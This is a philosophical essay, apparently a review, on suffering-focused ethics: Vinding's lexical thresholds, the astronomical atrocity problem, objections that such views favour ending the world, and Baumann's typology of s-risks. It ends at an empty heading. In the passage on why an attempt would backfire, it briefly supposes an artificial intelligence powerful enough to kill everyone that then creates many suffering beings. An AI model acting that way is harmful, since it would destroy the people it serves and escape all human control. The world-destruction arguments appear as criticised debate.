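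In practice, however, Vinding thinks suffering that looks mild still deserves attention, because some of it may be much worse than it looks. Intense pain that someone can bear at first will probably become unbearable if it lasts, and an observer usually cannot tell which kind a person is feeling. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) applies similar reasoning to a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer unendurably, and helping a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. We should expect 100 million of the small beings to be capable of such suffering, but only 510,000 of the larger ones. If the two groups live equally long and reach their worst states equally often, we should therefore help the small beings, even though each of them probably cannot suffer in this way.

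This answer makes mild suffering matter mainly as a sign that something worse might be happening. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) challenges this in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, using an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose we could either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe, knowing that none of these injuries would lead to anything worse, or take a one-in-*N* chance of sparing one person from torture, where *N* is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now suppose *N* distant galaxies each face the same choice, and none affects the others. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better in all of them together. But taking the gamble everywhere would spare one person from torture on average, so enough stubbed toes must be worse than one torture.

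Vinding mentions in a note that we could reasonably round very small probabilities down to zero. That gives the intuitive answer for one galaxy. But if the *N* gambles are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, which is too high to round to zero. Someone who follows this rule will therefore spare the toes when considering the galaxies one by one, but prevent the torture when considering them together.

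### A sequence of slightly milder pains

Philosophers say that one thing has lexical priority over another if any amount of the first outranks every amount of the second. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. Many people believe that a day of the worst torture is lexically worse than mild headaches, meaning that it is worse than any number of them. Critics usually argue against this view by moving from the torture to the headache in small steps.

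Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, gives an argument based on one by Tomasik. In it, someone burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. It seems worse to burn at 490 degrees for 10 days, worse still at 480 degrees for 100 days, and so on, with each step 10 degrees cooler and ten times longer. After 45 steps, the person is uncomfortably hot at 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. If every step makes things worse, the last situation must be worse than the first, so enough discomfort is worse than a day of burning.

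To avoid that conclusion, we have to say that at least one step does not make things worse. If it is the step from 320 to 310 degrees, then burning at 320 degrees is worse than any length of time at 310, even though the two feel almost the same. The steps can be much smaller. Bentham's Bulldog imagines people in hot water, where each step lowers the temperature by only a hundredth of a degree and multiplies the number of victims by a hundred. It's hard to believe that a difference nobody could feel would matter more than any number of extra victims.

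The alternative is to deny transitivity, the rule by which, if torture is worse than a broken leg and a broken leg is worse than a headache, torture must also be worse than a headache. But someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and end up back where they started, with three pennies less. Vinding mostly does not dispute transitivity and instead questions the steps of the argument.

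In the 2020 essay, he replies that temperature is not the same as suffering. A person kept at 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days would almost certainly find it unbearable long before the end, so he can agree that this fate is worse than a day of burning. He denies only that any number of merely uncomfortable moments could be worse. This answers the version with one victim, but we can restate the argument by adding people instead of days, with each person feeling only mild, brief discomfort.

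*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) sets out several other replies. One is that almost everybody already accepts a sudden lexical step. No number of neutral experiences is as bad as one slightly unpleasant experience, even though that experience is only a little worse than neutral. Perhaps there is a second step where discomfort turns into real pain, as the philosopher Justin Klocksiem argues, and a third where pain becomes unbearable. A different brain circuit might become active at each point, adding a new dimension of badness that starts at zero.

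Neutral experiences never add up to anything bad because each contributes nothing, while each mild pain contributes something. Vinding anticipates this difference and replies that mild pains also contribute nothing on the new dimension. But being on a separate dimension does not by itself give something priority. A box has length and height, and an extra millimetre of height need not matter more to its owner than an extra metre of length. We would still need a reason why the faintest activity in the second circuit outranks any amount in the first.

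If there is a threshold, Vinding thinks it most naturally lies where people can no longer consent to their suffering. Critics might object that two people could feel equally intense pain while only one of them consents to it. He suggests that consent changes the experience itself, containing its badness until the person can no longer consent. This is plausible for humans. For animals, though, he has to rely on how intense the suffering feels, and intensity seems to increase gradually, with no obvious place for a threshold.

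Another reply is that mild pains might count for less and less as they accumulate. If the first headache has a badness of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, all the headaches in the universe will never add up to 2, and a torture with a badness of 10 will always be worse. Bentham's Bulldog asks why a speck of dust in one person's eye should matter less because people in other galaxies have specks in theirs. Vinding had suggested in the 2022 essay that an extra headache is always equally bad when we compare it with other headaches, and that the shrinking numbers apply only when we compare headaches with something worse. This fits his view that each extra person in extreme agony is as bad as the one before. But it also means that how bad a headache is depends on what we compare it with.

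Vinding prefers to say that lexical priority comes in degrees. He takes the idea from the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who compares it to baldness. Losing one hair never makes anyone bald, but losing all of them does. In a sequence of 100 steps from agony down to discomfort, the claim that the worse pain is lexically worse might be true to a degree of only 0.01 at each step. If the degrees add up, the claim is completely true when the agony at one end is compared with the discomfort at the other.

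This is the most promising of his replies, because it spreads the break over so many steps that no single one looks absurd. But it also implies that, at some step, it is not completely true that a hundred thousand people in slightly milder pain are worse off than one person in slightly stronger pain. Bentham's Bulldog finds that unbelievable and doubts that badness can be vague. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley describes a similar choice for anyone who gives some good lives lexical priority. They must accept either that one of these lives is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the ranking of populations has radical gaps. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, nevertheless defends a lexical threshold as part of a theory that adds up everyone's welfare, and applies it to suffering populations as well as happy ones. So some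 philosophers whose theories do not start from suffering also support thresholds.

Vinding also questions representing suffering with ordinary numbers. A hundred people with a dollar each have as much money as one person with a hundred dollars, but a pain that someone rates at 100 does not consist of a hundred pains rated at 1. This is a good reason not to assume that such ratings can be added. It does not defeat the sequence argument, though, because that argument requires no numbers, only a judgment at each step about which of two situations is worse.

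### Can we trust our intuitions about huge numbers?

Hardly anyone would defend lexical priority without the intuition that no number of headaches could be as bad as torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should distrust this intuition because people are insensitive to large numbers. They will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If we cannot feel the difference between a million headaches and a trillion, our sense that no number would be enough is weak evidence that none would be.

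Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that we are also insensitive to the intensity of suffering. We know what a mild headache is like and have some idea of large numbers, but torture survivors report that nobody else can grasp what they went through. He adds that the studies of large numbers compare more and fewer victims of the same problem, and do not compare mild suffering with extreme suffering. He also imagines someone who thinks that ugly art is bad in itself, but that no amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. We would not attribute this view to a failure to imagine large amounts of ugly art.

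The example shows that insensitivity to numbers need not explain every lexical judgement. But the example is easy to accept partly because many people doubt that ugly art is bad at all when nobody minds it, whereas everyone agrees that headaches are bad. Nobody has measured whether we underestimate how bad vast numbers of headaches are more than we underestimate how bad torture is, so neither bias settles the question.

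People on both sides could still make the same decisions. Vinding points out that someone can reject lexical priority in theory and still believe that the universe could never contain enough mild suffering to be as bad as one instance of the worst. The 10⁴⁵ days in the burning example come to almost 3 × 10⁴² years, hundreds of millions of times more than the 10³⁴ years of life in Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans. But that is far below his figure of 10⁶⁰ years for minds running on other materials, so someone who expects a future that large cannot set the theoretical question aside so easily.

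### Is the badness of extreme suffering a moral fact?

So far, the argument has relied on a choice to sympathise with the worst off. In his fifth chapter, Vinding tries to show that we would be mistaken not to. He defends a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Readers who reject moral realism can still accept the principle of sympathy.

Vinding's argument has two premises. The first is that suffering is bad in itself and gives us a reason to prevent it. He says anyone in extreme suffering has to conclude that it truly ought not to exist. The second is that extreme suffering is worse than anything else in kind, not just in degree. It follows that what matters most about any action is how much it reduces extreme suffering. He admits that both premises are hard to argue for and that only direct experience can ultimately confirm them,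 just as nobody can know what red looks like without having seen it.

Philosophers often hold that we cannot derive how the world ought to be from facts about how it is. Vinding replies that suffering is a fact that includes an "ought". He says we feel directly that agony ought to stop, rather than inferring it.

But feeling that we must do something doesn't show that we ought to do it. A smoker who is trying to quit may feel strongly that she must have a cigarette, and it does not follow that she ought to have one. Vinding could answer that agony is different, and that anyone who has been through it knows this. He may be right, but that answer leaves nothing to discuss with people who disagree. The objection matters less for the first premise, since most people already agree that suffering gives us some reason to prevent it. It matters more for the second, because the strength of a feeling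 cannot show that it outranks everything else.

Vinding also has to explain why one person's agony gives other people a reason to act. Suppose John is in agony and reaches for a painkiller. If we think of a person as a series of moments of experience, the relief goes to a later moment than the one in which he reached for it. Vinding argues that nobody can give a good reason why this later moment should matter to John while a stranger's should not. Shared memories are not enough, because we would not think a stranger's agony mattered more if she happened to have John's memories too.

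The argument challenges people who care only about themselves, but they could also respond by caring less about their own future. Vinding assumes that hardly anyone would, since failing to protect yourself from future agony looks like a plain mistake. Many people would also say that John has a special reason to look after his own future and a separate reason to help strangers, and would see no contradiction in saying so.

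For the second premise, Vinding compares extreme suffering with other things that people value. He imagines the greatest scientists making discoveries while someone in the next room is in unbearable agony for as long as the research continues. If the discoveries will never help anyone and are valuable only as knowledge, he says, we should stop the research at once. Most readers will probably agree. Comparing extreme suffering with milder suffering is harder, and he again needs a threshold to do it.

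He argues that a sudden threshold would not be strange, because nature has many of them. A spring pulls harder the further we stretch it, until a tiny extra stretch breaks it and the force drops to zero. An atom jumps from one energy level to another with nothing in between. Some researchers have proposed that states of consciousness correspond to standing waves in the brain. Standing waves can also change shape abruptly, so a slightly stronger stimulus might produce a new and far worse kind of suffering.

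These examples show that small causes can have sudden effects, which is a fair answer to the claim that a threshold is impossible, but they don't show that suffering has one. Physicists can explain why springs break and why atoms jump, but nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that would put a threshold at a particular point between discomfort and agony. A sudden jump can also be finite. If a slightly stronger stimulus raised the badness of a pain from 10 to 1,000, the change would be abrupt, but 101 of the milder pains would still be worse than one of the stronger ones. Nothing in the behaviour of a spring resembles lexical priority, which requires that no number of the milder pains could ever be worse than a single stronger one.

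### The astronomical atrocity problem

Vinding imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 10²⁴, or one in 100 million, live in extreme suffering. He asks whether anything could justify creating that suffering, and calls this the "astronomical atrocity problem".

If we shrink the population to eight billion, about the number of people alive today, only 80 people suffer. Many would call that world far better than ours. At full size, the people in torment outnumber everyone alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one. The proportions are the same, so a reader who welcomes the small world but rejects the large one has to explain why size matters.

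| Moral view | Should we create the population? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Yes, unless a life of extreme suffering is at least 99,999,999 times as bad as an extremely happy life is good | There are 99,999,999 happy people for each one who suffers |
| Negative utilitarianism | No | Creating happiness has no weight of its own |
| Population asymmetry | No | We have strong reason not to create the miserable lives and no comparable reason to create the happy ones |
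| One person's happiness cannot make up for another's suffering | No | The people who suffer get nothing in return |
| Diminishing returns for happiness but not for suffering | It depends on how fast the returns diminish | Each extra happy life adds less, while each extra miserable life is just as bad |
| Mayerfeld's threshold of intensity and duration | No, if this much suffering lies beyond the threshold | No amount of good can outweigh suffering beyond that point |
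| Principle of sympathy for intense suffering | No | Preventing unendurable suffering comes before everything else |

For a classical utilitarian, the answer depends only on how many days of bliss it takes to outweigh one day of the worst suffering. If it takes 3,650, the happiness in this population outweighs the suffering about 27,000 times over. The suffering would outweigh the happiness only if it took more than roughly 100 million.

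If each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, the answer depends on how quickly that value diminishes. Suppose each miserable life counts as −1, and *n* happy lives together are worth *n* raised to some power below 1. With a power of ½, 10³² happy lives are worth only 10¹⁶, far too little to outweigh 10²⁴ miserable ones. With a power of 0.8, they are worth about 4 × 10²⁵, which is enough. The two balance at a power of 0.75. But even with a power of 0.8, a population with the same proportions would be bad overall if it had more than about 10⁴⁰ people. Vinding concludes that, on views like this, preventing suffering could deserve supreme priority on an astronomical scale even if it does not on Earth.

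The principle of sympathy would give the same answer if only one of the 10³² people suffered unendurably, and Vinding accepts that on this principle it would have been better if the world had never existed. Mayerfeld's threshold is less demanding, and Vinding supposes for illustration that it lies at the intense lifelong suffering of 10²⁰ beings. Enough happiness could then make up for a smaller amount of suffering, but the suffering in this population would be ten thousand times the limit.

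Defenders of the population can return to Rawls's question. Someone who did not know which of these lives would be theirs would face only a one in 100 million chance of torment. People accept worse odds of a terrible injury when they drive to see a friend. But drivers choose that risk, and nobody can ask people who do not yet exist. Knutsson, in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that exposing someone to a risk of extreme ill-being without their consent seems especially wrong. This objection is about how we may treat people, so even someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh suffering could accept it. But it also applies to ordinary parents, since no child agrees to be born, and the chance of extreme suffering in an ordinary human life is surely far higher than one in 100 million.

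Vinding warns against answering the question by extrapolating from daily life. A good meal can make up for a cold walk to the restaurant, but this does not show that enough happiness could make up for anything. The walk may not have been unpleasant overall, it was certainly not extreme suffering, and the same person took the walk and ate the meal.

Vinding raised the problem again in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism. Vinding complains that MacAskill discusses creating happy people without addressing whether any amount of good could outweigh the unrelenting suffering of, say, trillions of beings, although a very large civilisation would probably contain at least that much. Tomasik thinks it is wildly optimistic to expect only one miserable person in 100 million. If he is right, the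 real choice is harder for those who would create the population. If one person in a thousand were miserable, a classical utilitarian who considers a life of extreme suffering 3,650 times as bad as a happy life is good would also refuse to create it.

A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian may disagree about creating this population, but both would want to reduce the number in torment from 10²⁴ to 10²³ if that left no one else worse off. They would disagree if the same effort could instead create more happy people. The negative utilitarian would never choose that, but a classical utilitarian who accepts the rate of 3,650 to one would do so if the effort created more than 3,650 extremely happy people for every person it could have spared.

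## Would these views favour ending the world?

If preventing unendurable suffering comes before everything else, the surest way to do it might be to leave nobody alive who could suffer. Philosophers have raised this objection since the 1950s, mostly against negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive would otherwise endure some suffering before they died naturally, so if our only duty is to minimise suffering, the ruler ought to use the weapon. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the act plainly wicked.

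The argument assumes that the right act is always the one that leads to the least suffering, and that the weapon works perfectly. If some acts are wrong even when they reduce suffering, we can say that Smart's ruler should not fire, which answers the objection in principle. If our only reply is that no real weapon would work perfectly, then nobody should try this in practice, but the ruler in Smart's example should still fire.

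Smart was replying to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted us to aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and destroying humanity looks tyrannical. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and an explosion that killed everyone would leave no long run. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar objection in 1955 to his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. Hedenius's view is close to Vinding's.

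Toby Ord brought the objection to effective altruists in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since the violence would cause little suffering compared with the suffering in everyday life. He thinks most of us want humanity to continue because there is something positive in it, and a strict negative utilitarian can't give that reason.

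### What Vinding accepts

Vinding denies that giving priority to suffering implies, in practice, that we should end all life, but he admits that his stronger views do imply this in theory. Although the principle of sympathy implies that it would have been better if the world had never existed, he says the fault lies with the world, not the principle. He also accepts that it could be right to push a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were to let life continue with the extreme suffering it contains. A button that removed the extreme suffering and let everyone live might be better still, depending on what else has value.

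He doubts that pushing a button to end the world would be absurd. He asks whether we could watch whoever is suffering most right now and still feel sure that nobody should push it. He also asks whether we would push a button to create a world with such suffering in it, and argues that if we would hesitate, we should also hesitate to call ending such a world absurd.

A person could refuse to create the world and also refuse to destroy it, because an existing world has inhabitants who want to go on living. Vinding grants that destroying a world is not equivalent to declining to create one. He thinks death is bad because it frustrates preferences and cuts projects short, which is a reason against ending a world but not against leaving one uncreated. Under the principle of sympathy, however, billions of frustrated preferences matter less than one case of unendurable suffering.

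### Duties not to kill

Several philosophers who put suffering first avoid the objection by holding that other things matter too. Mayerfeld thinks no amount of bliss could justify the lifelong torture of one being, yet Vinding quotes him as "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life". Mayerfeld distinguishes believing that the world should never have existed from taking it upon ourselves to destroy the lives already in it. Clark Wolf suggests that a duty not to kill might override the duty to relieve suffering. He adds that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

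This is an answer in principle, because Mayerfeld and Wolf can tell the ruler not to fire even if the weapon is certain to work. It also points to a gap in Ord's essay, which he says argues against the asymmetry between suffering and happiness and not against the utilitarian part of the theory. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022), Vinding replies that many people combine the asymmetry with values that forbid destroying the world. The objection therefore depends on the utilitarian part as well.

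It is less clear whether Vinding can use this answer for his own strongest views. He says they are compatible with valuing liberty, autonomy and other things, since they imply only that extreme suffering matters most. But if extreme suffering outranks everything else, preventing it will override a duty not to kill whenever the two conflict. Smart made the same point about Popper's extra principles, arguing that anyone who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would override them. To keep the ban on killing, Vinding would have to treat it as a limit on what we may do to prevent suffering, rather than as one more value to weigh. Leighton did something like this in a 2011 book, saying we can "categorically refuse to intentionally destroy the planet" while doing our best to reduce preventable suffering.

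A ban on killing also doesn't answer some versions of the objection. The philosopher David Heyd imagined humanity ending without murder, through collective suicide and a decision to have no more children. Mayerfeld could object if someone forced that decision on people, because he values autonomy. But if everybody freely agreed to stop having children, neither autonomy nor a duty not to kill would explain what was wrong with it. Many people would still think something valuable had been lost, and a suffering-focused thinker could agree only by valuing the survival of humanity itself.

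A comparison that Vinding takes from Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, depends on the same assumption. An oncologist tries to eliminate cancer, but she does not succeed if her patient dies. Likewise, a Buddhist who tries to eliminate suffering does not succeed by destroying the world. The comparison works because we want the patient to live, since someone who cared only about the number of tumours would have no reason to call the treatment a failure.

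Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life. The revised theory bases value on needs instead of feelings. If staying alive is among our needs, even a painless death can harm us. But killing everyone now would also prevent all the frustrated needs of future generations, so a defender of the theory must still explain why we may not weigh this against the harm of the killing.

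### Are classical utilitarians any better off?

Classical utilitarians judge acts only by their results, so they too must approve of killing everyone if the results are good enough. Knutsson collected five cases that philosophers have used against one theory or the other.

| Case | Target | When killing everyone would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Negative utilitarianism | Someone can do it painlessly |
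| Paradise with Suffering | Negative utilitarianism | Life is a paradise but would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Classical utilitarianism | The future would contain more suffering than happiness |
| Suboptimal Earth | Classical utilitarianism | New beings, such as sentient machines, would replace us and make the total slightly better |
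| Suboptimal Paradise | Classical utilitarianism | Nobody suffers, but replacements would have slightly more well-being in total |

Sometimes only a classical utilitarian would have to approve of killing everyone. Suppose life on Earth will contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and someone could kill us all painlessly and replace us with a population with 1,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering. A classical utilitarian should favour the killing because happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 500, but a negative utilitarian should oppose it because suffering would rise from 40 to 500.

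Vinding offers a harsher case, in which a button would torture every being on Earth for years, destroy the world, and then create a new one with enough pleasure to make up for it all. Classical utilitarians would have to push it. In his 2020 book he also repeats David Pearce's frequent point that if the world's happiness and suffering otherwise added up to exactly zero, classical utilitarianism would favour destroying the world to prevent a single pinprick.

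In Smart's original case, however, classical utilitarians have a better answer. Nobody will replace the victims, and the happiness they would have enjoyed counts against firing the weapon. That answer depends on the future containing more happiness than suffering, which Knutsson doubts once we count animals. He cites an agricultural economist, F. Bailey Norwood, and an animal welfare expert, Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood's score was 3 and Shields's was −8, so experts can disagree about whether such lives are good or bad overall.

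Knutsson thinks the classical utilitarian's killings are more objectionable. He argues that we accept some killing that prevents worse things, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder people, but not killing people to make room for happier ones. But most of the ruler's victims would be neither suffering like the animal nor attacking anyone, so these examples do little to make the ruler's act seem better.

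He concludes that the objection gives no reason to choose classical utilitarianism over negative utilitarianism. A reader who believes that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the results can accept this conclusion and reject both theories.

At least one critic has accepted that conclusion. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) says that objections with a classical counterpart have "little force" when we compare negative and classical utilitarianism, and he looks for one without a counterpart. His main example is a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian must choose the torture once there are more than a trillion people.

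In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* (2022), Vinding points out that nobody who gives extreme suffering lexical priority would choose the torture, because no number of pinpricks could be as bad. He then offers a counterpart for classical utilitarians, a choice between two worlds. In the first, everyone lives a century without pleasure or pain. In the second, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one extra moment of mild pleasure. On the classical view, the torture and intense pleasure cancel out for each of these other people, leaving a tiny gain. With enough people, these gains outweigh the first person's torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose the world where everyone is tortured.

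Gustafsson replies to a milder version that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, people should find that the pleasures make up for the pains. Vinding rightly objects that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to prove, but his own examples persuade only readers who already doubt that pleasure can make up for torture.

### Why an attempt would backfire

Vinding also argues that anyone who wants to minimise suffering has overwhelming practical reasons not to try to end the world. Humanity may turn out to reduce suffering. If we disappeared, another civilisation might spread through our part of the universe and treat sentient beings worse than we would. Knutsson adds that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which live short and painful lives, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again.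 He also thinks most of the disasters people imagine would probably leave survivors. An artificial intelligence powerful enough to kill everyone might go on to create far more beings that suffer.

A failed attempt to end the world would leave it more frightened, less cooperative and less sympathetic to anyone who talks about preventing suffering. Vinding quotes the point, from an anonymous FAQ on negative utilitarianism, that a decent future differs much less from an empty one than from one that goes terribly wrong.

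Suppose an empty future contains no suffering, a decent one contains 1 unit and a terrible one 1,000, and that the chance of a terrible future is 10 per cent. The expected suffering is about 101. If an attempt to end the world has a 1 per cent chance of success, and failure raises the chance of a terrible future to 12 per cent, expected suffering rises to about 120. Lowering the chance of a terrible future from 10 to 9 per cent would reduce it to about 91, and people with almost any values could help do that.

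On the same figures, though, the attempt would reduce expected suffering if it had more than about a 17 per cent chance of success. Real attempts would probably have a much lower chance, and nobody could estimate it reliably. But Smart's ruler is certain to succeed, so the argument that an attempt might backfire does not apply to him.

Vinding therefore suggests that even people who care only about minimising suffering should adopt an absolute rule against trying to destroy the world. This is sensible advice, but Knutsson explains why such a rule does not solve the problem in principle. A utilitarian who adopts a rule because it usually has the best results still believes that breaking it would be right when that has better results. And a rule that suits most people may not suit a president or dictator with unusual power. Knutsson is criticising utilitarians in general, so classical utilitarians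 cannot escape the problem with a rule either.

Ord makes a similar objection about individual deaths. He argues that on most forms of negative utilitarianism, a painless murder does the victim a great favour and a health service that saves lives does harm. Vinding replies that early deaths cause lasting grief, citing a study in which bereaved parents had more depressive symptoms than other parents an average of 18 years later. Anyone who dies early also loses the chance to prevent other people's suffering. These are good reasons to protect life, but they concern the effects of a death on other people. To say that murder wrongs the victim, Vinding has to turn again to pluralist views, on which things such as achieving our goals in life matter in themselves.

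### Working with people who hold other values

Vinding rejects violence except in defence against aggressors, and he devotes a chapter to why people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate. In one example, taken from Ord, a Republican and a Democrat each plan to give $1,000 to their own party. Because the donations would largely cancel out, both donors are happier if they instead give the money to a charity they both like, which then gets $2,000. Ord calls such bargains moral trade. Vinding warns that they can also make people look willing to sell their principles, which would make others trust them less.

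He finds further support in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer simulations in which players met repeatedly. The winning strategy began by cooperating and afterwards betrayed only players who had betrayed it. When Axelrod added random mistakes, players did better if they forgave about one betrayal in ten, because a single error then did not lead to endless retaliation.

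These results are good evidence for keeping promises and forgiving mistakes in a movement that expects to exist for decades. They are weaker evidence against destroying the world, because cooperation benefits the players in the simulations only if they will meet again, and a ruler who kills everyone will have nobody left to meet. Knutsson describes an argument for cooperating even when there will be no later meetings. If the universe is vast, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do, and our decision to kill everyone would be evidence that they also do things we would hate. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which we consider what our decisions indicate as well as what they cause.

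Cooperation also matters because other people already share part of the goal. Vinding cites a Future of Life Institute survey, answered by more than 14,000 people, in which minimising suffering was the most popular aim for an ideal future civilisation. Those who chose it were describing a civilisation they wanted to exist, so they are natural allies against terrible futures but would surely oppose anyone who hoped for a future with no one in it.

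Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, adds that the most worrying s-risks may come from people or other agents who do harm deliberately, often because of conflict or hatred. Needlessly provoking opponents could so make the suffering that altruists want to prevent more likely, since an enemy might take revenge by attacking whatever they care about. He accepts that cooperation can go too far, because some opponents are aggressive and fear of confrontation can lead people to give up too much. He also doubts that a small movement can make the whole world more cooperative, and thinks it should start with its own conduct, including towards allies who disagree about facts.

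In his answers to readers in 2020, Vinding said effective altruists who focus on suffering are among the more careful and cooperative people with such views, and steer others away from naive conclusions. He therefore thinks other effective altruists would make the world more dangerous by shutting them out. He offers no data for this, but the argument gives even critics who find negative utilitarianism alarming a reason to keep talking to its supporters.

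Vinding is also cautious about opposing space settlement. He thinks settlement would probably increase suffering enormously, yet he warns that dogmatic opposition to it could be "astronomically bad". Campaigners would find it easiest to persuade people who already care about suffering. If those people stayed on Earth while others left, less compassionate groups would decide how to treat sentient beings across much of space. This argument assumes that somebody will settle space regardless, so it gives no reason to oppose a binding agreement that could keep everyone on Earth.

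## Which futures do the books want to prevent, and how likely are they?

Vinding thinks space settlement would probably increase suffering enormously, but a huge population in space would not have to be miserable. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts the possible causes of such suffering into three types, which he also uses in *Avoiding the Worst*. He offers his examples as informed guesses, since medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. He adds that all the scenarios he describes might make up only a small fraction of s-risks.

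### By-products, cruelty and nature

In an incidental s-risk, people cause suffering as a by-product of getting something else they want. Factory farming already works this way. Farmers cage hens because cages make eggs cheap, and most people who buy the eggs either don't think about the hens or would prefer them not to suffer but won't pay more. Something similar could happen with artificial minds. Animals learn from pain what to avoid, so Baumann suggests that negative signals might also help machines learn faster, and that a sufficiently advanced machine might suffer from them. Scientists might experiment on simulated minds that can feel, and other people might make such minds fight for entertainment.

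In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose. For example, a dictator might create billions of artificial minds to torture them. The motive could be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge. It could also be strategic, as when one side in a war threatens to do something terrible unless the other gives in, and then carries out the threat. The possible remedies depend on the motive. No substitute would satisfy someone who wants the victims to suffer, whereas a cheap substitute for eggs could end the caging of hens.

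A natural s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering that no powerful agent causes. Wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another alive, and Baumann would call such suffering a natural s-risk if it were common on many planets. If people took wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental, because the settlers would have caused it while pursuing another aim. He worries less about natural s-risks than about incidental and agential ones. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

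Baumann also separates known s-risks, which we can already imagine, from unknown ones. Factory farming in space is a known s-risk, while an unknown one might depend on a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Unknown s-risks must add something to the total probability, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how much. He also distinguishes suffering that someone could prevent from suffering that no one could. Distant parts of the universe are moving away from us so fast that we can never reach them, so he sets aside whatever happens there. Finally, he classifies s-risks by whether the victims would be humans, other animals or artificial minds, and concentrates on the last two because he expects people to neglect them most.

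### How much suffering makes an s-risk?

How likely an s-risk is depends on how much suffering it takes to count as one. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) required an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In the typology, he requires several orders of magnitude more than current suffering, which could be a much lower threshold. Suppose animals have suffered at today's rate for 500 million years. A future with a thousand times today's rate would then take 500,000 years to match that total.

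The FAQ also quotes a definition by Althaus and Gloor, who compare the suffering an event would cause with the suffering we expect in the future. Someone who expects a terrible future would therefore require far more suffering than an optimist would before calling an event an s-risk.

Rozas finds Baumann's definition too restrictive because it implies that industrial animal farming was not an s-risk that came true. Baumann does draw this conclusion in a footnote in the typology, because animal farming falls short of the required scale. Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings, so farming may not even have multiplied the total amount of suffering on Earth.

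Rozas adds that nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies between hurting a finger tomorrow, which is clearly not an s-risk, and misery throughout the galaxy, which clearly is. He would rather count any possible future that may bring about "substantial" suffering, but that word is no more exact than "astronomical", and it would cover an ordinary war. Baumann can exclude factory farming from s-risks and still regard it as a moral catastrophe. But if even factory farming doesn't count, we know of no s-risk that has ever come true, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from how often they have happened before.

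Rozas also objects to the focus on total suffering. He imagines that we fill the universe with people whose lives are amazing except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. If there were 10³² people and each had five such minutes, the total would be about 10²⁷ years. Rozas says Baumann's definition would make this wonderful future a very serious s-risk.

The objection works against a definition that mentions only the total. Vinding counts an experience as suffering only if it is bad overall, so he could ignore a slight ache during a delightful conversation, but Rozas could change the example so that those few minutes are bad overall. It would be easier to add the word "severe" to the definition. In *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel spoke of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", which excludes mild discomfort however many people feel it.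 Baumann often writes about severe suffering, so he could easily accept this change, although he would then have to say where severe suffering begins.

Rozas considers two other options. We could look at average well-being, but this would miss the kind of future the books most want to prevent, because in Vinding's population of 10³², the people in torment are too few to change the average much. Or we could count only lives that contain more bad than good, but then a year of torture in a long and otherwise happy life would not count. Rozas accepts that each of these options has unwelcome implications, but he doubts that counting the total is the least bad of them.

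### How many beings could there be?

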